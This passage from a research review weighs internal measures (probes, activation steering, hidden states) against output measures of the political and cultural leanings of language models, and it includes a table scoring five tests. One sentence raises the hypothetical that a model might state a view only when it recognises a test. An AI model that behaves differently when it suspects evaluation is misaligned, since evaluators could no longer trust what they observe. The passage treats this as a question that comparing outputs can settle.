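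The other standard reply is to change a direction and see whether the text changes. If it does, the model can evidently use that direction, but it may not normally do so. Telling a model to answer as a conservative also changes the text, without showing that the model was already conservative. Adding a large vector may produce text that the model would never write by itself. Blocking or removing something, as Arif and colleagues did, is better evidence about how a model normally works.

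*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) notes that steering one behaviour may unintentionally alter many others. Dang and colleagues could not steer a model along one axis of the cultural map without also moving it along the other. The two axes are also correlated in human survey data, so the model may have learned a real connection.

Whether a model holds a view depends partly on the definition. If holding a view means leaning one way by default, over many prompts and without being asked to speak for anyone, then the model's outputs determine whether it holds one, and an internal measure can only predict or explain those outputs. One possible objection is that a model doesn't hold a view if it states it only when it recognises a test. Hidden states might reveal that a model is doing this, but the claim still implies that the model will answer differently when it doesn't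 suspect a test, and checking this requires outputs.

### Models that outsiders cannot inspect

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not let outsiders read the hidden states of their commercial chatbots. Researchers ran these experiments on open models, mostly with 3 to 27 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the systems most people use. The companies could run the same tests themselves, but outsiders would have to trust their reports. Surveys and writing tasks work on any chatbot, which gives output measures a large practical advantage even where an internal measure is more informative.

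### Results on the five tests

| Test | Political leanings | Culture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Not shown: probes carry over to news outlets but have not beaten an output test | Partly: hidden states beat the prompt's words, but not an output test of equal cost |
| Hidden differences | Partly: steering reveals what Qwen's refusals conceal, though audits had found the same leaning | Partly: models contain knowledge that they do not express |
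| Early warning | Not shown | Not shown for values; the location of culture neurons helps to predict lost knowledge |
| Stability | Not shown: probes detect concepts steadily, which is not the same as a steady leaning | Not shown |
| Control | Passed in several small models | Passed, mostly for knowledge and norms |

Arif and colleagues measured hidden states and answers on the same models and scenarios, but they used the hidden states to explain the answers. A direct comparison would test how well internal and output measures each predict the same behaviour, given equal resources.
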